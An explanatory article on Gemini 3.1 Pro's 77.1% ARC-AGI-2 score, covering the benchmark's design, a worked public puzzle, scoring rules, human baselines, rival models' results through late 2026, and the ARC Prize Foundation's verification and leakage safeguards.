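# Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2: how it was measured, how rival models compare and what it shows

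## What is ARC-AGI-2, and what does one of its puzzles ask?

ARC-AGI-2 is a test for AI systems, made of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the test in March 2025. In February 2026, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, up from 31.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, three months earlier. Newer models have since scored higher, but Gemini's rise still needs explaining because the designers wanted puzzles that neither people nor machines could prepare for.

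According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to define general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He published a set of grid puzzles as a first attempt to measure it, and called the set the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The name later became ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), to avoid confusion with other tests. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what small children already have, such as a sense of objects, simple counting, and a grasp of which shapes touch or enclose each other. Every puzzle, or "task", has its own rule.

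That first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the second version, describes this history. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks. By early 2024 the record was still around 34%, although developers had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold in between. Scores then rose quickly. The winner of the 2024 competition reached 53.5%, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76%, or 88% with an estimated $20,000 of computing per task.

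By then the test itself had also proved flawed. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidate programs until one fitted. About half the test therefore rewarded computing power. Four competitions had also used the same 100 hidden tasks, and the organisers had given entrants some 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the tasks.

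Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt is its president, according to ARC Prize. The foundation runs the yearly competition and tests commercial models. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun in late 2021. It kept the grid format, but its designers removed from the test sets every task that any entrant in the 2020 competition had solved (ARC Prize, 2025).

### A puzzle worked through

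The public task numbered 00576224 is about as small as these puzzles get. Kar (2026) prints its grids as digits in *A Multi-Stage Rule-Chaining Framework for Compositional and Interpretable Cognitive Reasoning*, with each digit standing for a colour. The solver gets two examples:

```
Example 1                    Example 2
input    output              input    output
7 9      7 9 7 9 7 9         8 6      8 6 8 6 8 6
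4 3      4 3 4 3 4 3         6 4      6 4 6 4 6 4
         9 7 9 7 9 7                  6 8 6 8 6 8
         3 4 3 4 3 4                  4 6 4 6 4 6
         7 9 7 9 7 9                  8 6 8 6 8 6
         4 3 4 3 4 3                  6 4 6 4 6 4
```

The test input is a block with 3 2 in its top row and 7 8 in its bottom row.

In both examples the output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input. The top two rows are the input block repeated three times, and so are the bottom two. The middle two rows repeat the block with left and right swapped, which in example 1 gives 9 7 over 3 4. So the rule is to tile the block three by three and mirror the copies in the middle two rows.

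A solver who looks at example 2 first may well conclude instead that the block is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise. There the block is 8 6 over 6 4, and the middle band repeats 6 8 over 4 6. A quarter-turn produces exactly that because the colour 6 sits in two opposite corners. Example 1 rules this out, because a turn would give 4 7 over 3 9 and the grid has 9 7 over 3 4. Much of the work in these puzzles is checking each rule that fits some of the examples against all of them.

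The correct answer is:

```
3 2 3 2 3 2
7 8 7 8 7 8
2 3 2 3 2 3
8 7 8 7 8 7
3 2 3 2 3 2
7 8 7 8 7 8
```

A solver who stuck with the quarter-turn would get 30 of these 36 cells right but score zero, since only a perfect grid counts. The solver doesn't have to state the rule, though. Someone who sees the middle band as shifted one cell sideways, rather than mirrored, will draw the same grid, because the two operations give the same result on a block two cells wide.

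People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but language models usually get them as text. The task files store each grid as a list of rows, so the test input above is `[[3, 2], [7, 8]]`. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* notes that the colour assigned to each number is arbitrary. A typical prompt, printed in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), explains that every cell is an integer from 0 to 9 representing a colour, asks the model to infer the transformation from the solved examples, and then lists the grids. The model has to choose the answer grid's height and width and write out the whole grid.

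Grids can measure up to 30 by 30 cells, so most prompts are far longer than this one would be. According to EvalScope's *ARC-AGI-2*, a documentation page for software that runs such tests, the prompts for 120 public tasks average about 8,000 characters, and the longest exceeds 25,000. Writing a grid as text also obscures some of its geometry. A cell's right-hand neighbour is the next number in the list, but the cell below it can be as many as 30 numbers later. A vertical line, which a person sees at a glance, reaches the model as the same digit repeated at regular intervals.

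Nearly all the models that do well on these puzzles are reasoning models. Before they answer, they write intermediate text in which they can propose a rule, try it on the examples and discard it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 reasoning tokens from Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer. Developers usually offer a setting for how much a model thinks, called reasoning effort, with levels such as low, high, xhigh and max. This setting can greatly affect the score. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, cite the Foundation's measurements of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 42.4% at xhigh.

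### What makes the second version harder

Like most ARC-AGI-1 tasks, task 00576224 has a single rule that applies everywhere in the grid. Chollet and colleagues wanted the second version to have larger grids, more objects and, above all, rules that combine. In public task 898e7135, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of matching shape. In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on that of the previous one, so the solver can hardly find the last position without working through all the earlier ones.

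Some rules depend on context. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver must pull out shapes and stack them at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline shows which side. Other rules involve symbols that have a meaning only within the task. In e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. At the launch, ARC Prize reported that the models of early 2025 tried symmetry checks and mirroring on such tasks and noticed connecting elements, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

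Another public task, 1ae2feb7, gives a fair idea of the difficulty. As Santilli describes it on a personal website, a vertical red line divides the grid, and the solver counts how many cells of each colour lie to the left of the line in every row. To the right of the line, each colour repeats at a spacing equal to its count, starting from the first column. Where two colours fall on the same cell, the one that was nearer to the line replaces the other. If a row has two blue cells and, closer to the line, three green ones, blue goes into columns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to the right of the line, then green goes into columns 1, 4, 7 and 10, replacing the blue in columns 1 and 7. None of these steps is hard, but the solver has to work out all of them, including the order of painting, from a handful of solved examples.

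People also take several times as long on the new tasks as on the old ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a third version in which the solver explores small games, reports an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports a lower average for its tasks, 2.7 minutes.

Models of the time scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In tests that Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025, o3 at medium effort scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The system that won the 2024 competition scored 56.0% and 2.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2% and 0.9%. GPT-4.5, a large model that answers without a reasoning phase, had scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in March. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, which seems reasonable because 3% of a 120-task test is only three or four puzzles.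 The smaller o3-mini at high effort scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May one.

### How an answer earns its score

An answer counts only if the grid's height, width and every cell are correct. People and machines both get two attempts at each test input. ARC Prize says it allows the second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses to settle, and to protect solvers against ambiguities that the designers overlooked.

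Most tasks have one test input, but some have two or more. The 120 public evaluation tasks have 172 test inputs in total. Descriptions differ on how to score a partly solved task. The official repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, counts a task as solved only when all its test inputs are answered correctly. Nguyen and Trinh describe the score as the average, over tasks, of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly, so one right out of two earns half a point.

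The published scores suggest the second method was used. With 120 tasks and no partial credit, a model could score 76.7% (92 tasks) or 77.5% (93 tasks), but nothing in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% corresponds to 92.5 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% corresponds to 37⅓ tasks, which would make sense if the model solved one of the three test inputs in a task.

### The four sets of tasks

The tasks come in four sets, and it matters a good deal which of them a score refers to.

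| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format and training models |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private | 120 | Unpublished, but AI companies' servers receive them during tests | Verified scores of commercial models |
| Private | 120 | Unpublished, and systems run on them offline | Final ranking in the prize competition |

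Sources give different sizes for the training set. The 2025 competition report lists 400 tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1, the same number as in ARC-AGI-1's own training set. The official repository, the launch announcement and the Foundation's guide all give 1,000. The larger number is the one to use because it describes the files that anyone can download, which mix old and new tasks.

Training tasks range from very easy to very hard. The other three sets are meant to be equally difficult, and Chollet and colleagues divided the tasks among them so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Scores on the three sets should therefore be comparable, but the public tasks, or discussions of them, may have been in a model's training data. This problem, known as contamination, makes scores on the unpublished sets more reliable. The 77.1% is a score on the semi-private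 set, and the Foundation ran the test itself.

### How well people do

ARC-AGI-1 never had a proper human baseline for its hidden tasks. Two people had tried them and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, between November 2024 and May 2025. Their occupations and their experience of programming, mathematics and puzzles varied, but none of these clearly predicted how well someone did. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved.

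Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs, of which 62% succeeded. They counted any puzzle that a participant had open for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who skipped a puzzle after ten seconds was recorded as failing it. This presumably makes the average lower than what people could manage if they had to persist.

The designers also used the study to choose the test's tasks. They included a task in the three evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts per test input. Humans are said to score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 because of this rule. The figure means that at least some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but it doesn't show how many puzzles any one person would solve.

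The other common statement, that humans score 60%, describes the average participant. The launch announcement lists both figures, as "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" and "Human panel (average)". They are compatible because a group can solve every puzzle between them even if each member fails often. If ten people tried each puzzle, each with an independent 60% chance of solving it, fewer than one puzzle in 500 would be left without two solvers. Real failures cluster on the harder puzzles, and between two and ten people tried each of the final tasks, so the designers did have to remove some candidate puzzles.

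The average depends on what one counts. The 62% covers all the candidate tasks, including those the designers later discarded. For the remaining tasks, the paper reports that people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. An earlier version of the same paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), instead says that the average participant solved 66% of the tasks they attempted, and that 75% of the people who tried a given test input solved it. The 60%, the oldest of these figures, dates from March 2025, before the last round of testing, which may be why it is lower.

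A model that takes the test alone is comparable to a single participant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% is above the average participant's score, whether that is 60% or 66%. The 100% belongs to a group whose members could make up for one another's failures. A group of different models, credited with every puzzle that at least two of them solved, might also score higher than its average member.

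## What did Google announce, and how did rival models score then and since?

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 as a preview for developers, businesses and users of the Gemini app, with general release to follow. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the model "a step forward in core reasoning" and supports this with a single test result, the verified score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opened a post about the release with the same score, as quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* by the blogger thezvi.

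Google added that this was "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". The ARC-AGI-2 score did more than double, from 31.1% to 77.1%, but the share of puzzles a model solves is not a quantity of reasoning, and Google's results on other tests rose much less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the score was already too high to double and went from 91.9% to 94.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, the score without tools had room to double but rose only from 37.5% to 44.4%. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, the score fell slightly, from 81.0% to 80.5%. The other score that came closest to doubling was on APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks, where it rose from 18.4% to 33.5%.

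### The ARC-AGI-2 row in Google's table

These figures come from a six-model comparison table on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Google marks the ARC-AGI-2 row "ARC Prize Verified" and lists each model's reasoning effort.

| Model | Company | Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | high | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 58.3% |
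| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | xhigh | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | high | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | xhigh | no score |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, "high" is the top of three thinking levels and, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news article on the release, the default for developers who don't choose one. Anthropic has a "max" level above "high", and OpenAI's "xhigh" stands for extra-high. So Google compared the models at or near the most thinking each company offered. That seems fair, although the companies' top settings may not allow the same amount of thinking.

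Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by 8.3 percentage points, or ten tasks out of 120. This is its largest lead over the best model from another company on any test that Google scored in percentages, which may be why Google put ARC-AGI-2 in the announcement. Google also published tests on which Opus 4.6 came first, and thezvi gives it credit for that and for including Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two days earlier.

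Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models had also just made large gains on ARC-AGI-2 from one version to the next. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6, a document describing the model's tests and safety, lists the previous Sonnet at 13.6% and the previous Opus at 37.6%. Sonnet gained about 45 points and Opus about 31, compared with Gemini's 46. An explanation of Gemini's gain based only on something specific to Google would not account for Anthropic's gains.

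### Why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each have two scores

*Gemini Takes the Lead* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 69.2%, while Google's table gives 68.8%. Both numbers are correct, because the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model at several effort levels, and it scored 69.2% at high and 68.8% at max. Anthropic also used the max score in its own table and mentioned the high score in a footnote.

Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% at high effort and 68.8% at max effort, a difference of half a task. Anthropic explains in the system card that the model uses up its available thinking tokens on these puzzles at every effort level, so the scores come out nearly the same. The high-effort run had an allowance of 120,000 tokens. On a different test, where high effort also beat max, Anthropic says it reported the lower max score to avoid cherry-picking.

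Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher at high effort (60.4%) than at max (58.3%), a somewhat larger gap than Opus 4.6's. Using each model's best verified score instead of its score at the top setting doesn't change the order, but it reduces Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 from 8.3 points to 7.9 and its lead over Sonnet 4.6 from 18.8 to 16.7.

The two scores for GPT-5.2 have a different cause. Google's table has 52.9%, while Anthropic's, published in the same week, has 54.2%, which is the score of the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* reproduces OpenAI's own results, which list 52.9% for GPT-5.2 and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro at high effort. Anthropic's GPT-5.2 column also matches the Pro version on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so Anthropic evidently used the best result from any version of GPT-5.2. Google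 left out the Pro version, but including it would have changed little, since 54.2% is still below the scores of both Anthropic models.

### Deep Think, the higher score that Google left out

Google also left out a higher score of its own. A week before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes as a "specialized reasoning mode", and reported a verified score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. So 77.1% was not a record when Google announced it. *Gemini Takes the Lead* counts ARC-AGI-2 among the tests on which Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the state of the art, which is true only if one excludes Deep Think. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* notes that other AI systems had already scored higher.

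It is reasonable to leave Deep Think out of a table of standard models. Google offered it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan and, through an early-access programme, to selected researchers, engineers and businesses, whereas developers in general could build on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think also cost about fourteen times as much per task. However, readers could mistake the top score in such a table for the best result available.

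Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results, and thezvi now describes Deep Think as a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning the same trained model run with more computation. When the updated Deep Think came out, thezvi and others took it to be the existing Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it. Google would then have raised the score from 31.1% to 84.6% without a new model, by using more computation on each question and organising it well. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later made this much less plausible.

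*Gemini Takes the Lead* describes Deep Think as separate from the low, medium and high effort settings that developers can choose. But according to *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier*, Google overhauled the high setting in Gemini 3.1 Pro so that it behaves like a lightweight Deep Think. The model scored 77.1% at high effort, so that result may already reflect some of what Deep Think does.

An earlier version of Deep Think scored 45.1% in November 2025, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). That score makes it possible to separate the two effects, at least roughly.

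| | Standard model | Deep Think | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 31.1% | 45.1% | 14.0 points |
| February 2026 | 77.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 points |
| Rise | 46.0 points | 39.5 points | |

Deep Think raised scores in both November and February, but moving from the November systems to the February ones raised them far more. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from the model and its ordinary settings. This division is rough, because Google may also have improved Deep Think between the two dates, and because the rebuilt high setting counts here as part of the standard model.

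### Scores on ARC-AGI-1

The Foundation also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the older ARC-AGI-1 test, which Google did not include in its table. The model scored 98%, according to an ARC Prize statement that thezvi quotes. Opus 4.6 had scored 94.0% at high effort, as Anthropic reports, and Sonnet 4.6 had scored 86.5%. The Decoder gives 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 86.2% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was at 75%, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that compares that model with its rivals.

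Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore led on both tests, but the older one, ARC-AGI-1, no longer separated the models well. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were nearly tied on it, at 86.5% and 86.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet's better score and GPT-5.2's were more than seven points apart. Gemini 3 Pro solved three-quarters of the older puzzles but less than a third of the newer ones.

The 98% was also close to a limit that no model has yet passed. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of the models it tested between June and November 2026, lists ten with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and none with more. The first was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, and the latest was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The ten models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so they are not equally good at these puzzles, and they probably got the same total on the older test because they made the same mistakes.

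ARC Prize does not explain the figure. The most likely reason is that the ten models fail on the same few tasks. If the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 has 100 tasks, like the hidden set used in the early competitions, then a score of 98.5% means missing one and a half tasks, for instance one whole task and one of the two test inputs in another. Those tasks could have a mistake in the official answer, allow more interpretations than two attempts can cover, or just be very hard.

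Results on the public tasks fit the idea that a few tasks remain hard to solve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists how that model, released by Anthropic in July, did on each of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model failed four tasks at both high and max effort, and one more at only one of those settings. Extra thinking evidently did not help with the first four. However, these results cover one model on a different set of tasks, and they don't show whether the problem is in the tasks or the model.

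### How the ranking changed after February

OpenAI was the first rival to respond, in March. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%, according to The Decoder. The standard version was still behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Pro version was just behind Deep Think. Deep Think held the record until 23 April, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at xhigh effort. It beat Deep Think by the equivalent of only half a task, but at about a seventh of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have led for about two months among standard models, which excludes special modes such as Deep Think and Pro versions such as GPT-5.4 Pro.

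Anthropic took longer to pass Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high, according to ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026). ARC Prize excluded the max-effort run because repeated timeouts kept the model from finishing the set. A week later, Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 89.2%. OpenAI retook the record in July with GPT-5.6 and has held it since, according to ARC Prize.

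| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Highest score so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | yes |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | no |
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | no |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | yes |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | no |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | yes |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | yes |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | yes |
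| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | yes |

A score of 95.8% leaves the equivalent of five out of 120 tasks unsolved. The other leading companies are close behind, with 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. The differences are equivalent to only two or three tasks, so ARC-AGI-2 is losing its ability to distinguish the best models, as ARC-AGI-1 had done by February.

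The later figures differ slightly in kind from those in Google's table, because ARC Prize gives each entry one score per test without naming the effort level, and some entries combine several versions of a model. The GPT-5.6 entry, which covers versions named Sol, Terra and Luna, shows 92.5%, while a later release of Luna has its own entry, at 59.6%. The Opus 5 entry shows 90.4%, the model's score at max effort, and ARC Prize reports that it scored 88.3% at high effort.

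Smaller models passed 77.1% in the summer. Google's Flash models are lighter and faster than its Pro models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.6% in August, matching Deep Think's score from six months earlier. Flash scores did not rise steadily. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 72.1%, but the Foundation's table lists its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at only 60.4%. The next two versions reached 84.6% and 89.2% within six weeks.

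Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took about two months longer. V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 61.4% at the end of July, and V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September. An update, V4.1 Flash 1017, reached 78.1% on 17 October, almost eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

Of the 38 entries that ARC Prize dates between 9 June and 20 November, 21 scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in February. They include small models from the leading companies, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 (61.3%), but also Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (60.4%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (61.4% in September).

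## What does "ARC Prize Verified" guarantee?

On 4 November 2025, about three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, ARC Prize (2025) introduced the "ARC Prize Verified" label that appears in Google's table. The Foundation had tested selected models on hidden tasks from the start, but companies had begun to quote their own ARC-AGI scores at product launches and when raising money. Those scores were hard to compare because companies could use different tasks and prompts. Now only scores that the Foundation obtains on its hidden tasks count as verified.

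The label makes it very unlikely that Google inflated the 77.1%, but it gives much less information about how the model became good at these puzzles.

### How the Foundation tests a model

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, the Foundation first decides whether to test a model at all. To qualify, companies that sell access to their models must have revenue above $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than one test. This is a modest safeguard, since a company could presumably train a model on puzzles without making it worse at anything else.

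The Foundation then writes a configuration file with the model's name, its reasoning effort and the number of tokens it may use. The test software sends the 120 semi-private tasks to the company's API, the interface through which outside developers use the model. The Foundation gives the model no tools for running code and no web search. A search could help the model, and its queries might reveal parts of the hidden tasks. The Foundation also doesn't add a harness, meaning software around the model that could store notes for it or check its answers.

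ARC Prize runs the set once, so luck affects the result to some extent. A run may cost at most $10,000 at retail prices, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks.

According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Foundation marks the remaining tasks as wrong if a model doesn't produce complete output. But the testing policy also lets the Foundation leave out a whole effort level when technical faults keep interrupting the run, as long as it explains why. It left out Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort for this reason. The same kind of fault could therefore lower a model's score or leave it with no score at that effort level.

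The Foundation publishes the test software and the configurations. For the public tasks, it also publishes each model's answers and the time, cost and score for each task. Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can run the same software on the 120 public evaluation tasks. The result should be close to the verified score, because the designers made the public and semi-private sets equally difficult. The semi-private tasks are secret, so nobody outside the Foundation can repeat the verified run.

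The policy is nine months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, so some of its rules may not have applied in February. The $10,000 limit was already in place in December 2024, when Chollet reported a score for OpenAI's o3 at that limit (quoted in Willison, 2024). The test software was also already public. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists it as openly licensed and last updated on 30 January 2026, and SourcePulse's *arc-agi-benchmarking* describes its file of model configurations.

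The evidence for other rules is later. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that the Foundation gives models no tools, though that paper is about the newer test. By June, the Foundation was insisting that companies keep no copies of its tasks. The rules about single runs and conflicts of interest appear in the November policy but may well predate it.

### How the hidden tasks could leak

Every test of a commercial model sends the semi-private tasks to the company that made the model. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks "carry some risk of leakage" for this reason. Before Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested, Google's servers must have received them at least three times, for Gemini 3 Pro and for the two versions of Deep Think.

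Companies receive the tasks without their answers, so a company that kept copies would have to solve them before it could train a model on the solutions. That would not be hard, since there are only 120 tasks and people take a few minutes on each.

Chollet and colleagues also used the semi-private set for the interim rankings in the 2025 competition, which received 15,154 entries. The scores revealed a little about the set, and such repeated scoring had also been a weakness of ARC-AGI-1. This matters less for Gemini because the scores went to competitors and didn't include any of the tasks.

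The Foundation's main defence is to require zero data retention, which means a company doesn't store the prompts or the model's answers after processing them. The Foundation also signs confidentiality agreements with some companies. These are promises, and the policy mentions no inspection of a company's servers. But several large companies have agreed to them, and a company caught breaking its promise would lose far more than it could gain from a slightly higher score.

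The second defence is to replace the test about once a year. ARC-AGI-2 was eleven months old when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, and ARC-AGI-3 came out a month later. But the Foundation still runs ARC-AGI-2 on new models, so more companies have received the tasks, some of them many times. Any concern about leakage therefore applies more to the scores above 90% from the second half of 2026 than to Gemini's.

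The third defence is to compare scores on public and semi-private tasks. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between the two as a possible warning. For example, a model that scores 90% on the public tasks and 75% on the semi-private ones has probably seen some of the public tasks in training. If a later model from the same company scores 92% and 91%, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well.

Comparing public and hidden scores to check for leaks works better on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, so even a model with no prior exposure should score higher on them. On ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are about equally hard, so a model would get similar scores on both whether it had seen neither set, seen both, or practised on thousands of similar puzzles. A small gap on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

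For systems that outsiders submit, the Foundation accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than three percentage points. Three points is fewer than four tasks, so chance alone could easily push a legitimate system's results past the limit.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the zero-retention rule led the Foundation to hold back its tests of a leading model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and new terms took effect the same day. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic said that zero retention was "not available", so organisations that had previously used Claude with zero retention would have to give it up to use Fable 5.

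Anthropic stored requests to detect misuse, not for any reason related to tests. Some kinds of misuse are visible only when many requests are stored and analysed together, for instance when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored data. A small group of reviewers could see it in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log recorded every access. Anthropic also said that it had never trained on business customers' data without permission (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

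DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the Foundation rejected these terms and declined to run its verified tests, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the tasks. Anthropic then suspended worldwide access to the model, Fable 5, on 12 June after a directive from the US government, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

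Anthropic changed its terms at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. It had talked to more than 100 business customers, and many, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use a model that required retention. Willing reports that Anthropic promised a new system that would keep monitoring data in storage controlled by the customer. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. A later version of Anthropic's help page says more generally that some organisations will receive notice that they can use "Fable" on those terms.

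ARC Prize now lists Fable 5's 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so it did eventually test the model, but its table doesn't give the terms of the test. The Foundation was most likely among the organisations to which Anthropic granted zero retention, since the Foundation's policy still requires this from every company whose models it tests. It could also have made an exception and accepted the 30-day retention period, but nothing in the policy suggests that it did.

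The table dates Fable 5's score of 89.2% to 9 June. That must be the model's release date, because the Foundation was refusing to run the test at that time. If the test took place after 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5%, and Fable 5's score was a record only when results are ordered by release date.

Even with Anthropic's safeguards, stored copies of the tasks create risks that don't depend on the company wanting to cheat. A reviewer might read the tasks, an intruder might steal them, or someone might later add them to a training set by mistake. The Foundation gave up the chance to report on a much-discussed model in its first days to avoid those risks, which is good evidence that it takes the rule seriously. Zero retention still requires trusting the company, since one that wanted to cheat could do so under either arrangement.

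### Who pays for the tests, and who checks them

Anthropic is not on the donor list that the Foundation displayed in March 2026, so the dispute doesn't show how the Foundation would treat a corporate donor. Google is on the list. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* shows that it gave $100,000, the largest disclosed amount and about 14% of the disclosed total. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, personally gave another $5,000.

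When ARC Prize announced the verification programme in November 2025, it also announced donations from five AI labs. It planned to spend the money on games, technical infrastructure and outreach for ARC-AGI-3, not on testing models on ARC-AGI-2. Its homepage from about that time names Ndea, xAI, Google, Prime Intellect and Nous among its supporters, and these are presumably the five labs.

The Foundation's policy is that donors get no special access to hidden tasks and have no influence on what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. If the Foundation tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release, whether or not the company likes the result. Companies may also donate free use of their models, and the Foundation discloses these donations.

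The donor page from March is less strict than the November policy, which rules out any special influence for sponsors over the development of tests. On the page, ARC Prize offered "select donors" a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future tests, and said it might invite large donors to join its board. The Foundation may have changed its practice between the two documents, or it may not count advice as influence. The page's donor list also had small gaps, with one donor's amount and another's name missing. None of this could have changed the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which the designers had completed before Google's model existed. But a company that helps choose what the next test measures could gain an advantage on that test.

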